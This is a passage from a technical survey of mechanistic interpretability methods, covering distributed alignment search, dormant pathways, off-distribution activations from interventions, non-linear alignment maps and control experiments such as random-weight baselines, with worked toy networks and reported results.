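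Across 78 tasks and six models with up to about a billion parameters, swapping a DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of these combinations, the DAS swap changed the output although swapping the whole activation had no detectable positive effect, even together with one other region. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire input. Some gaps elsewhere were large. When one model processed a film review, swapping the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 had 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire input, while swapping the DAS direction had 86 per cent.

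The excess came mostly from the training objective. The usual DAS loss keeps rewarding a larger effect even after it exceeds the effect of swapping the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect alone is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the variable.

An excess over the whole-state effect also doesn't prove that a swap used a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 that passed the other tests had an FLDD of 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole residual stream. But the toy network's illusory direction has no excess, since swapping it has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison doesn't settle whether such effects are illusions.

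### Checks for a dormant pathway

A researcher who has found a promising direction can look for a dormant pathway in several ways:

1. **Search the residual stream instead of an MLP's hidden neurons.** Makelov and colleagues recommend this because all the information at a token has to pass through the residual stream, so a signal can't bypass the place being tested. It can still travel through other tokens, and the excesses that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured were in the residual stream, so this reduces the risk without removing it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also chooses subspaces that depend little on each other, rather than those with the largest effect.

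2. **Swap the whole activation at the same place.** If the learned direction has a large effect and the whole activation has almost none, the direction probably doesn't show what the network does in ordinary runs. The two inputs should differ only in the variable being tested, since swapping everything also changes any other variable on which they differ.

3. **Remove the disconnected part.** In an MLP, the output matrix determines which part this is. The researcher should rescale the remaining part to length 1 before swapping, so that the swap transfers the full difference along it. A large drop in the effect is a reason for suspicion, but the toy network shows that this test can't settle the matter alone.

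4. **Trace the direction in ordinary runs.** Earlier components should write different values along it when the variable changes, and later components should read them. In GPT-2, the S-inhibition heads wrote the position signal along the residual-stream direction, while the MLP did not normally write it. This is the most direct check because it doesn't depend on the state that the swap creates.

5. **Restrict what later parts can do.** A researcher can hold later neurons within their normal ranges, as Liu and Chen did, or keep the later attention patterns as they were in the base run. At the 4,300 places where only DAS had a detectable effect, fixing attention removed 75 per cent of the summed effect. It removed only 10 per cent of the whole activation's effect across all the places tested. An effect that survives may still depend on an unusual combination of normal values.

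6. **Report how often the answer changes as well as the logit difference.** The ordinary accuracy and the size of the original gap should accompany both.

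## Activations the network would never produce

A swap can work through a dormant pathway only if it creates an activation that ordinary inputs don't produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues ask how often interventions create such off-distribution activations and when these undermine an explanation.

### A swap that leaves the circle

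Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the activations from all possible inputs fill a circle of radius r centred on zero. One input gives the activation (r, 0), at the right-hand edge, and another gives (0, r), at the top. Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41\,r$$

No input produces this activation, although each of its two values comes from a real input. No swap can land farther from the centre. If the activations were spread evenly over the circle, about 9.5 per cent of swaps between random pairs would land outside it.

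Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinate values between activations in a region always keeps them inside it only if the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. A region without dents or holes must therefore be a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. The same applies to the rotated coordinates that DAS learns. Quantities that tend to occur together break this condition. For example, copying only the country from "Paris" into "Tokyo" would produce a Japanese-speaking city in France, which few prompts describe.

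Researchers usually measure how far the new activation is from those that prompts produce, because requiring an exact match would be too strict. A language model accepts a finite number of prompts up to a given length, so its natural activations are isolated points with gaps between them. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, almost surely produces activations that no prompt can. But such an activation could still be very close to a natural one.

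### How far common interventions go

Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of intervention in language models: mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between the activations in two conditions; replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it; and Boundless DAS on the price-tagging task.

In each case, the researchers compared the altered activations with the natural ones they were meant to imitate. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to turn it into the other. For all three interventions, this distance was greater than the baseline distance between natural activations. Grant and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their findings wrong.

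*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates sparse autoencoders with another measure, the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of two sets of points. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between reconstructed and real activations was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations.

Steering can move activations much further from their natural values. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the steering vectors were about 77 times as large as the median natural change in a Qwen model's activations, and 26 times as large in a Llama model. At the natural size, steering had almost no effect. A swap along one direction copies a value that the network has produced along that direction, so it can't be as extreme. It can still combine that value with others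 in a new way.

### Harmless changes

A change along a disconnected direction does not invalidate a claim about the output. The directions that have no effect on a single layer's output form the null space of its weight matrix.

A change along a direction that the network does use can also be harmless. Suppose an activation holds two quantities, a and b, where b is about 1 when a is low and about 3 when a is high, and b affects later layers only through its sign. Copying b = 1 into an activation with a high value of a creates a new combination, but later layers produce the same result as they would with b at about 3. An explanation of this network therefore need not account for b's exact value.

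### A class change through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how the answer can change for the wrong reason. It takes an activation of four numbers, passes it to three hidden units and adds up their values. A positive total means class A, and zero means class B. Each unit applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero:

```
u1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
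u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
score = u1 + u2 + u3
```

Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the average for class B from the average for class A gives the mean difference (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the result of adding this difference to each class B activation.

| Activation | Values | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
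| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, as intended. But B1 changes class only because of the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural activations. The edit to B2 gives the hidden units exactly the values they have for A1, so the rest of the computation is the same as for a normal member of class A.

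Each edited activation is 0.87 from the nearest natural one, whether the comparison includes both classes or only class A, so this distance doesn't distinguish the two edits.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activation onto the region between the natural class A activations. This turns off the third unit and undoes the change of class, which they take to confirm that the original effect was not genuine. The projection turns both edited activations into (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A1 and A2. All three hidden units are zero there, so the network classifies the average of class A as class B. The projection therefore also undoes the harmless change to B2. The edit to B1 activated the third unit, which is better evidence against that edit.

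### A change that appears only in another context

An edit can also give the expected answer in one context and an unexpected one elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the network with a third class, C, and a number v that comes from the context. The class with the highest score wins, and ties go to the class listed first:

```
A = u1 + u2 + 0.5·u3
B = 0.25
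C = u3 + v − 1
```

For the edited B1, u3 is 0.5 and the other units are zero. The scores for A and B are both 0.25, and the score for C is v − 0.5. When v is 0.5, the answer is A, so the edit looks successful. When v is 1, the score for C rises to 0.5 and the answer becomes C.

None of the natural activations would lead to C in that context. Their third unit is zero, so their score for C is v − 1, which exceeds 0.25 only when v is above 1.25. (The paper puts this threshold at 1, where the score for C is zero.) When v is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited activation therefore gives an answer that no natural one would. The edited B2 doesn't have this problem, because its hidden units match A1's in every context.

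A researcher who tested the edit only at low values of v would see a perfect result. Ruling out every dormant change would require testing in every possible context, which isn't feasible. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

### Harm depends on the claim

B1 and B2 are equally good evidence that adding the mean difference makes the network answer A in the original context. That may be enough for someone who wants to control the network. But the result for B1 doesn't support the claim that the network normally separates the classes this way.

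The same distinction can matter when no unit is silent. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, a network decides by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

The first two numbers are always equal on natural inputs, so they cancel. With (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, swapping only the second number gives (1, 3, 1, 1). The output changes from 1 to −1, the same as the source's output. The swap correctly shows that the output depends on the second number when the others stay fixed, but this number does not determine the answer in ordinary runs. A check for newly active units would find nothing unusual. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

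Even a change that has no effect on later layers can matter if the claim is about what the activations contain rather than how the network uses them. Testing some claims also requires unusual states, such as those produced by the joint swaps that Kadu and colleagues used to test for interactions between two parts. A rule against all off-distribution activations would therefore leave some explanations untested.

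### Pulling swapped activations towards natural ones

Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to DAS training. The causal model specifies the value each variable should have after a swap. The researcher finds natural inputs with those values and averages their activations. The penalty then pulls the swapped activation towards this average.

In the equality task, for example, swapping the left equality from DEFF into AABC should make both equalities false. The target would be the average activation for inputs such as ABCD, in which neither pair matches. If h′ is the swapped activation and t is the target, the penalty is

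$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h' - t\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', t)$$

The penalty's first term grows with the distance between the two vectors, and its second term shrinks as their directions align. The researcher multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual DAS loss.

On the price task, a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the IIA. The existing prompts rarely contained the exact combination of prices and amount that a target needed, so the researchers generated a matching prompt for every swap.

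They also tried a version that applies the penalty only within the subspaces for the causal variables and drops the usual DAS loss. They tested it on artificial activations with 18 numbers, of which two determined the class and 16 were noise. A small network learned to sort these into ten classes. On classes left out of the DAS training, the results were:

| Training objective | Distance from natural activations | IIA |
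|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The IIA was already near its maximum with the usual loss here, so the researchers made the test harder. They trained alignment maps on four closely spaced classes and tested them on four widely spaced ones, and vice versa. The maps trained with the new loss did better than those trained with the usual one.

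Across 30 training runs, greater distance from natural activations went with lower accuracy outside the training classes. The fitted line was

$$\mathrm{IIA} = 0.989 - 0.342 \times \text{distance}$$

with an R² of 0.73, which means that distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it may sound. The runs mixed three training objectives, which could have affected distance and accuracy separately. The errors around the line were also very uneven, so a few poor runs may have had a large influence on it.

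The penalty shrinks harmless divergences as well as harmful ones, and it requires inputs that match the causal model's prediction for each swap. An average of natural activations can also be a bad target, as it is for class A in the ReLU network. Grant and colleagues present the penalty as a first step and say they still lack a reliable way to identify harmful divergence.

### Whether staying close is enough

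Later methods keep interventions near natural activations without needing a causal model. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, on one billion activations from a language model's residual stream. To correct a steered activation, they added noise to it and used the diffusion model to remove it, which moved the activation back towards the natural ones. The language model then produced more fluent text for the same strength of steering.

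*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along a curved surface fitted to natural activations. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, this gave outputs closer to the model's normal outputs than moving activations in a straight line did. *MANCE* (2026) proposes that edits restricted in this way disturb other concepts less than unrestricted edits with the same effect on the target concept.

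These methods are designed for better control and are harder to use for testing an explanation. A correction that moves the activation after a swap may change other variables or partly undo the swap, just as the projection in the ReLU network also undid the harmless edit.

The distance between the base and source activations also matters, even when both are natural. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a component's measured effect includes its interactions with other components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. The interactions are negligible if the model is nearly linear over that range.

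Liu and Chen tested whether distance from natural activations reveals a wrong mechanism, using the language models to which they had added hidden pathways. On the task of choosing "he" or "she", successes that depended on a hidden pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Two common distance measures ranked the false success as more unusual than the genuine one only 21 to 46 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, normal-looking change was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while genuinely changing the answer often took a larger one.

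Distance measures also flag harmless changes. When Liu and Chen set three distance measures to catch 90 per cent of harmful changes in a small artificial network, the measures also flagged 93 to 100 per cent of harmless changes in the null space. A test by Grant and colleagues flagged only 4 per cent. It adds the part of an edited activation that lies outside the nearby natural region to natural activations from other inputs, then checks whether the output changes. But in the language models, this test ranked false successes above genuine ones 23 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

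*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, automatically flags activations that diverge by more than a set distance. It labels a flagged activation harmful if the patch has at least a tenth of the effect of the original difference. Swapping a genuine variable should also have a large effect, so this label is better treated as a reason to check further.

Liu and Chen had more success when they penalised unusual activity later in the network rather than at the place of the swap. Before they added this penalty, at least 98.5 per cent of DAS successes in GPT-2 small on the "he" or "she" task got most of their effect from planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. With the penalty, that share fell below 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. But when they barred DAS from the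 directions most likely to carry the real signal, the penalty made successes rarer, and at least 92 per cent of those that remained still relied on the planted pathways.

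## How flexible the mapping may be

In distributed alignment search (DAS), the alignment map can only rotate an activation. The definition of causal abstraction requires only that the map be reversible and that each causal variable have its own part of the transformed activation. With a more flexible map, researchers could find variables that no rotation can separate. But the map could also perform part of the computation, which researchers would then wrongly attribute to the network.

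### A map that supplies a missing step

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example that fits the hierarchical equality task. One program works out the left equality L and the right equality R, then compares them. Another stores L and the final answer A, then outputs A:

```
L = (x1 = x2)
A = ((x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4))
output = A
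```

Nothing in the second program depends on the stored L. But A is true exactly when L and R agree, so anyone who knows L and A can work out R. An alignment map can therefore turn the pair (L, A) into the pair (L, R), and back again. With AABC as the base and DEFF as the source, a swap goes like this:

1. The base run stores L = true and A = false, which the map turns into L = true and R = false.
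2. The source's L is false, so the swap gives L = false and R = false.
3. The map turns this pair back into L and A. Since L and R agree, it writes A = true, and the program outputs "true".

This is the predicted answer, and the same steps work for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100 per cent. But the map itself compared the two equalities in step 3. Swapping the stored L without using the map would leave the answer at "false".

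No rotation could do this. Suppose a network stores L and A in two neurons, as 1 for "true" and −1 for "false", and reads its answer from the sign of the second. After a linear swap, the second neuron holds a weighted sum of the four numbers from the two runs. For the answer to be right every time, this sum would always need the same sign as the product of three of those numbers (the source's L, the base's L and the base's A), which is impossible for a weighted sum.

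### Any algorithm on any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. One could write the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
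2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each causal variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy it if the arithmetic is exact, and found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced identical activations in a small trained network. The third assumption can fail because some language models cannot make every token their top answer, but such failures seem to be rare.

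A simplified case shows why the proof works. The inputs are numbered, with AABC as number 12 and DEFF as number 57. The map gives AABC the code (12, 12) and DEFF the code (57, 57), so either coordinate identifies the input. If the first coordinate stands for L, copying it from DEFF's code into AABC's gives (57, 12).

No ordinary input has this code, so the map can turn it into any unused activation. We can define the map to identify both inputs from the code, compute the algorithm's answer, which is "true", and select an activation that makes the network output "true". The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Any activation close enough to it also works, so there are always enough unused activations to assign a different one to each swapped code. The map turns ordinary codes back into their original activations, and the fifth assumption ensures that the network's outputs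 for those are correct.

The network contributes very little to this success. It only has to give different inputs different activations and be able to produce each answer. Checking how far the swapped activation is from natural ones might not expose such a map either. Activations very close to a natural one produce the same answer, so the map could place the swapped activation right next to that of an ordinary input with the desired answer.

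The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can find one from a limited number of examples, or that a map learned on some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting, since it needs perfect information about both the activations and the network.

### High scores on untrained networks

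Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to see what a search finds in practice. The first assigned variables to individual neurons, the second was the usual rotation, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space as well as rotate it.

They started with small networks trained on the equality task. When they used a rotation, the IIA for the two equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original DAS experiments, but it was close to its maximum in every layer when they used the non-linear map. Only a researcher who used the rotation would have concluded that the equalities are easier to find early in the network. The most complex map also scored over 80 per cent on new pairs in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

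For one causal model, which represents the identity of the first item, the IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with every map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. The non-linear map scored below 55 per cent even on the 1.28 million pairs it was trained on. When the researchers trained it on only 1,000 pairs, it scored over 99 per cent on them, so it probably lacked the capacity to fit the larger set. The network had also moved inputs with the same two equalities closer together, which makes them hard for a map to distinguish. In the researchers' samples, the smallest distance between such inputs fell from 0.085 before the first layer to 0.0003 in the third.

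They then studied the Mary and John task in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The causal variable was again whether the repeated name came first or second. The test considered only the two names as possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100 per cent under a non-linear map when their weights were random. The 31-million and 70-million-parameter models scored lower when fully trained than they did with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that long training had made the information in these small models harder for the map to extract.

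The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task. A model that gets an input wrong also fails the swap of that input with itself, but random sampling rarely pairs an input with itself, so the model's score can still look perfect.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100 per cent only as training advanced. A rotation came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

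### The earlier dispute over probes

Researchers had already faced a similar choice with probes. A linear probe can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, while a more powerful probe can itself learn to compute the property being probed for. If different inputs produce different activations at every layer, a sufficiently powerful probe could recover any property of the input from any layer, so its success would be no evidence of how the network represents that property.

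Sutter and colleagues list several proposed solutions, including measuring how much a probe can memorise, weighing its accuracy against its complexity, and training it without labels. None settled the dispute. A flexible alignment map can cause the same problem in interchange interventions, which had seemed to avoid it because the network's own later layers have to produce the answer. The map reads the variable from the activation before the swap and determines which activation the later layers receive after it, so it can control the answer as well.

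### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the map to individual neurons doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and counted the explanations that passed. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to place the algorithms' variables in the network with an IIA of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

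They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The gates only had to be consistent with the neurons' activations in ordinary runs, so the 159 placements are better evidence about swaps.

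Even that number probably overstates the disagreement. In another XOR network, two neurons hold "A or B" and "not both A and B" under one successful explanation, and "neither A nor B" and "both A and B" under a second. These explanations differ only in which activations count as "true". XOR also has just four possible inputs, so an explanation could fail on only 16 pairs of base and source. Other networks of this size had about ten successful placements on average, from two or three algorithms.

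As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of successful placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one successful placement. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but this effect levelled off after four functions.

Counting every valid circuit is impossible in large networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers would therefore have at least that many possible continuations. They don't claim that the same holds for language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

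### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest response is to keep the map linear, as DAS does. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis that networks store information in linear subspaces. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that concepts have repeatedly been observed to behave like approximately linear directions, though the directions for one concept seldom align perfectly in realistic settings.

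Sutter and colleagues tested linear maps on networks whose algorithms they knew. Let p, q and r stand for whether each of three pairs of items matches. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is equivalent to "q and (p or r)". They trained one network to follow the first formula and hold "p and q" and "q and r" in its second layer. They trained another to follow the second formula and hold q and "p or r" in the same layer. The table shows the approximate IIA for each.

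| Formula the network follows | Formula tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 100% | 100% |
| First | Second | 75% | nearly 100% |
| Second | Second | 100% | 100% |
| Second | First | 65% | 100% |

The linear map identified the right formula in both networks, and the non-linear map did not distinguish them. This is good evidence for linear maps when the variables are linear. But training had placed the variables in chosen neurons, so the test gives little evidence about networks that store variables in other ways.

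There is evidence that some networks encode variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix in language models, as well as non-linear codes for sequences in recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. A circle need not be a problem for DAS, because it lies in a plane, and swapping the whole plane replaces one day with another. Olah and Jermyn similarly note that linear features can have more than one dimension.

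Two variables can share a plane in a way that no linear map can separate. Suppose the angle of an activation around zero encodes the day, and its distance from zero encodes how confident the network is. The base activation is (2, 0) and the source activation is (0, 1), a quarter turn away and half as far from zero. Copying only the day should give (0, 2). Swapping the first coordinate gives (0, 0), swapping the second gives (2, 1), and swapping both gives (0, 1). Swapping along a slanted direction doesn't give (0, 2) either. A map that converts the two coordinates into an angle and a distance would give (0, 2), but it isn't linear.

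A low score from a linear map could therefore mean that the variable is absent or that it is stored in a form the map cannot capture. Linear DAS also cannot settle whether networks store variables linearly, since the method is built on the assumption that they do. Sutter and colleagues found it suggestive that the rotation's score followed the Pythia model's accuracy while the non-linear map's score did not, but they could not turn this into a formal argument for linearity.

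High scores also require careful interpretation, because linear DAS sometimes scores above chance on random networks. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues find false features with linear maps and conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

### Requiring success on new inputs

Philosophers have long debated a more general version of this problem, namely what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto those of the computation, so that each step in one matches a step in the other. Several "triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers proposed a stricter condition, that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation.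 The theorem about alignment maps poses a similar challenge to a stricter standard, under which the mapping must also hold under interventions.

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction as the right account of what it means to implement a computation, but accept that it leaves open which mappings should count. Looser limits on the mappings can lead to too many claims about what a system represents. They argue that generalisation and prediction offer the most useful way to approach the question.

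An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this approach. In their main test on the Pythia models, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in training. When they used different names for training and testing, even a complex map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model, so the earlier perfect score on that model had apparently depended on familiar names. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent, and the rotation did fairly well.

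It is less clear how different the new inputs must be. In the equality experiments, the non-linear map scored over 80 per cent on random networks even though its test pairs were new. Success on new inputs can rule out a map that memorises, but not one that does the computation itself. The map that turned (L, A) into (L, R) uses a rule that works for any input, so no choice of new letters would reveal this. The non-linear map's perfect score on new names in the trained Pythia model is ambiguous for the same reason. The map may have found a variable that the rotation partly missed, or it may have done some of the computation itself.

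### Penalising complexity

A researcher could instead prefer simpler maps, or report the IIA for maps of increasing complexity. In the Pythia results, the random model needed a map with several layers, while one layer was enough for the trained model. This suggests that training made the variable more accessible, which a single score from the eight-layer map would not have shown.

But no principle determines how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is reason to expect linear variables. Otherwise, they see no alternative to weighing accuracy against complexity in each case. The map from (L, A) to (L, R) needs only one comparison, so a complexity penalty strong enough to exclude it might also exclude the conversion to an angle and a distance.

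Preferring simpler explanations has a similar weakness. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also ask whether one should reject an explanation because it has one more component than a completely different rival.

Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter, mechanism-level definition, which requires each rule in the causal model to correspond to a part of the detailed system, in addition to matching results under interventions. The program that stores L and A would fail this requirement if the causal model contains R, because no part of the program computes the right equality from the last two items alone. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples satisfy the definition, and a network that mixes its variables across many neurons may not divide into parts neatly enough for the definition to apply.

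### Accepting several explanations

Another response is to give up the search for a single explanation. If an explanation helps people predict or control a network, it may not matter that other explanations do too. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS this way. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

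The two descriptions of the program that stores L and A are related in much the same way. Suppose someone changes the stored L from "true" to "false" and leaves A alone. In terms of L and A, the output stays the same because it depends only on A. In terms of L and R, the change reverses both values, so the output stays the same because it depends only on whether they agree. The two descriptions give the same prediction for every possible change to the program, so anyone who only wants to predict its output can use either.

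The two descriptions still differ on whether the program uses the left equality it has stored. The description in terms of L and A implies that it doesn't, while the other treats L as one of the two causes of the answer. Swaps can't settle this, because the descriptions differ in which quantities they treat as the program's separate parts. Someone who plans to edit the program has a practical reason to choose L and A, since these are the values it stores and an edit would change.

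Many of the explanations that fit a trained network are not equivalent in this way. Researchers usually test them on a limited set of swaps, and two explanations that agree on those swaps can make different predictions about others. At most one can be right about each disputed swap, so accepting both would mean skipping a test that could tell them apart.

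## Controls that a score has to beat

Suppose a swap test on BERT gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 95 per cent. To interpret this, a researcher needs to know what the same procedure would score if the explanation were false. Guessing would score 50 per cent on a yes-or-no task. But distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts up to hundreds of thousands of numbers to make swaps succeed, so it might score higher than that even in a network that doesn't contain the variable. A control repeats the procedure without something the explanation depends on, such as the trained weights or the right causal model.

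### Random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so a high score there must come from the search. Geiger and colleagues ran this control on the hierarchical equality task in the paper that introduced DAS. The IIA stayed at about 50 per cent in small random networks, but rose as they widened the hidden layers, reaching 64 per cent when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. It rose because a wider layer contains more random responses that the search can use.

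The original entailment experiment on BERT did not include a control with random weights. Sheng (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, repeated the experiment and got an IIA of 87, 89 and 95 per cent in three runs on the trained model. In a BERT with random weights, the IIA was 36 per cent with 64 dimensions for each variable, 38.5 per cent with 128 and 39 per cent with 256. Sheng gives chance as 50 per cent and counts the result as a clear pass.

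A score this far below chance is odd, and Sheng doesn't explain it. The most likely reason is the scoring method. Sheng measures performance on the task itself with the F1 score, which is calculated separately for each answer and then averaged. If two answers are equally common and a network always gives the first, its F1 is 0.667 for that answer and 0 for the other, which averages 0.333. The randomised networks scored exactly 0.333 on the task. If Sheng scored the swaps in the same way, a network that always gives one answer would get 33 per cent, and one that gave the same answer 92 per cent of the time, whatever the input, would get 39 per cent. The random BERT still passes the control, since 39 per cent is no sign that DAS found anything, but its score should be compared with a baseline of about a third.

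Sheng also randomised the trained model gradually, starting at the output. Randomising only the final classifier left the IIA at 95 per cent. When the top layer was random too, the model gave the same answer to every input, but DAS still scored 68 per cent. It scored 70 per cent when the next layer was also random. The score reached the floor only when the top five layers were random.

Sheng takes the decline as evidence that DAS depends on what the network has learned. But the scores of 68 and 70 per cent show how DAS can mislead. If every ordinary input leads to the same answer, a swap that changes the answer must put the network in a state that none of those inputs produces. DAS had apparently found trained information in layer 9 and a way to carry it through the random layers to the output. Randomising only the layers above the swap is therefore a harder control to beat than randomising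 the whole network.

All these results are for rotations. With nonlinear alignment maps, random networks have reached 100 per cent.

### Wrong labels and wrong causal models

A search could also succeed by memorising its training pairs. To test this on the trained BERT, Sheng kept the same pairs but shuffled the answers that the causal model predicted for them, and the IIA was 50.7 per cent. Sheng also replaced negation and entailment with two invented variables, whose values were random for each example, and got 50.3 per cent. The training loss was 77 for the right causal model, 680 for the shuffled answers and 2,373 for the invented variables, so DAS could not fit the wrong targets even in training. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the high score on MoNLI, even though the rotation has nearly 590,000 entries.

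Sheng acknowledges that these causal models were obviously wrong. Shuffled answers follow no pattern, so a search can fit them only by memorising. A plausible rival explanation gives the same answer as the favoured one on many swaps, so it can score far above 50 per cent even when it is wrong. When Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow one of two equivalent formulas, the other formula still scored 65 or 75 per cent with a linear map.

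On MoNLI, Geiger and colleagues tested a rival causal model whose only variable was the identity of the word that differs in the first sentence. In layer 9, it scored 93 to 96 per cent, compared with 96 to 100 per cent for the negation and entailment model. In layer 7, the rival scored higher, at 88 or 89 per cent against 65 to 67. These comparisons are loose because each causal model has its own set of swaps, and the negation and entailment model has two variables to get right. The rival also may not be wrong, since BERT does store the two words' identities. But the small gap in layer 9 shows that beating shuffled labels by 45 points doesn't settle which explanation is right. To settle it, a researcher has to test the rivals on swaps for which they predict different answers.

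### Attaching the variable to arbitrary words

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a control between these two extremes. It uses a consistent rule that a search can learn, but nothing about predicting text would lead a language model to follow it.

They used 29 tasks on English grammar and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They swapped a single direction in the residual stream and measured

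$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right)$$

where *p* and *p′* are the probabilities before and after the swap, and the subscripts *b* and *s* mark the right words for the base and the source. Suppose a swap changes the probability of "is" from 80 to 20 per cent and that of "are" from 10 to 40 per cent. The odds were 8 to 1 for "is" and are now 2 to 1 for "are", so the effect is log(8 × 2), or about 2.8.

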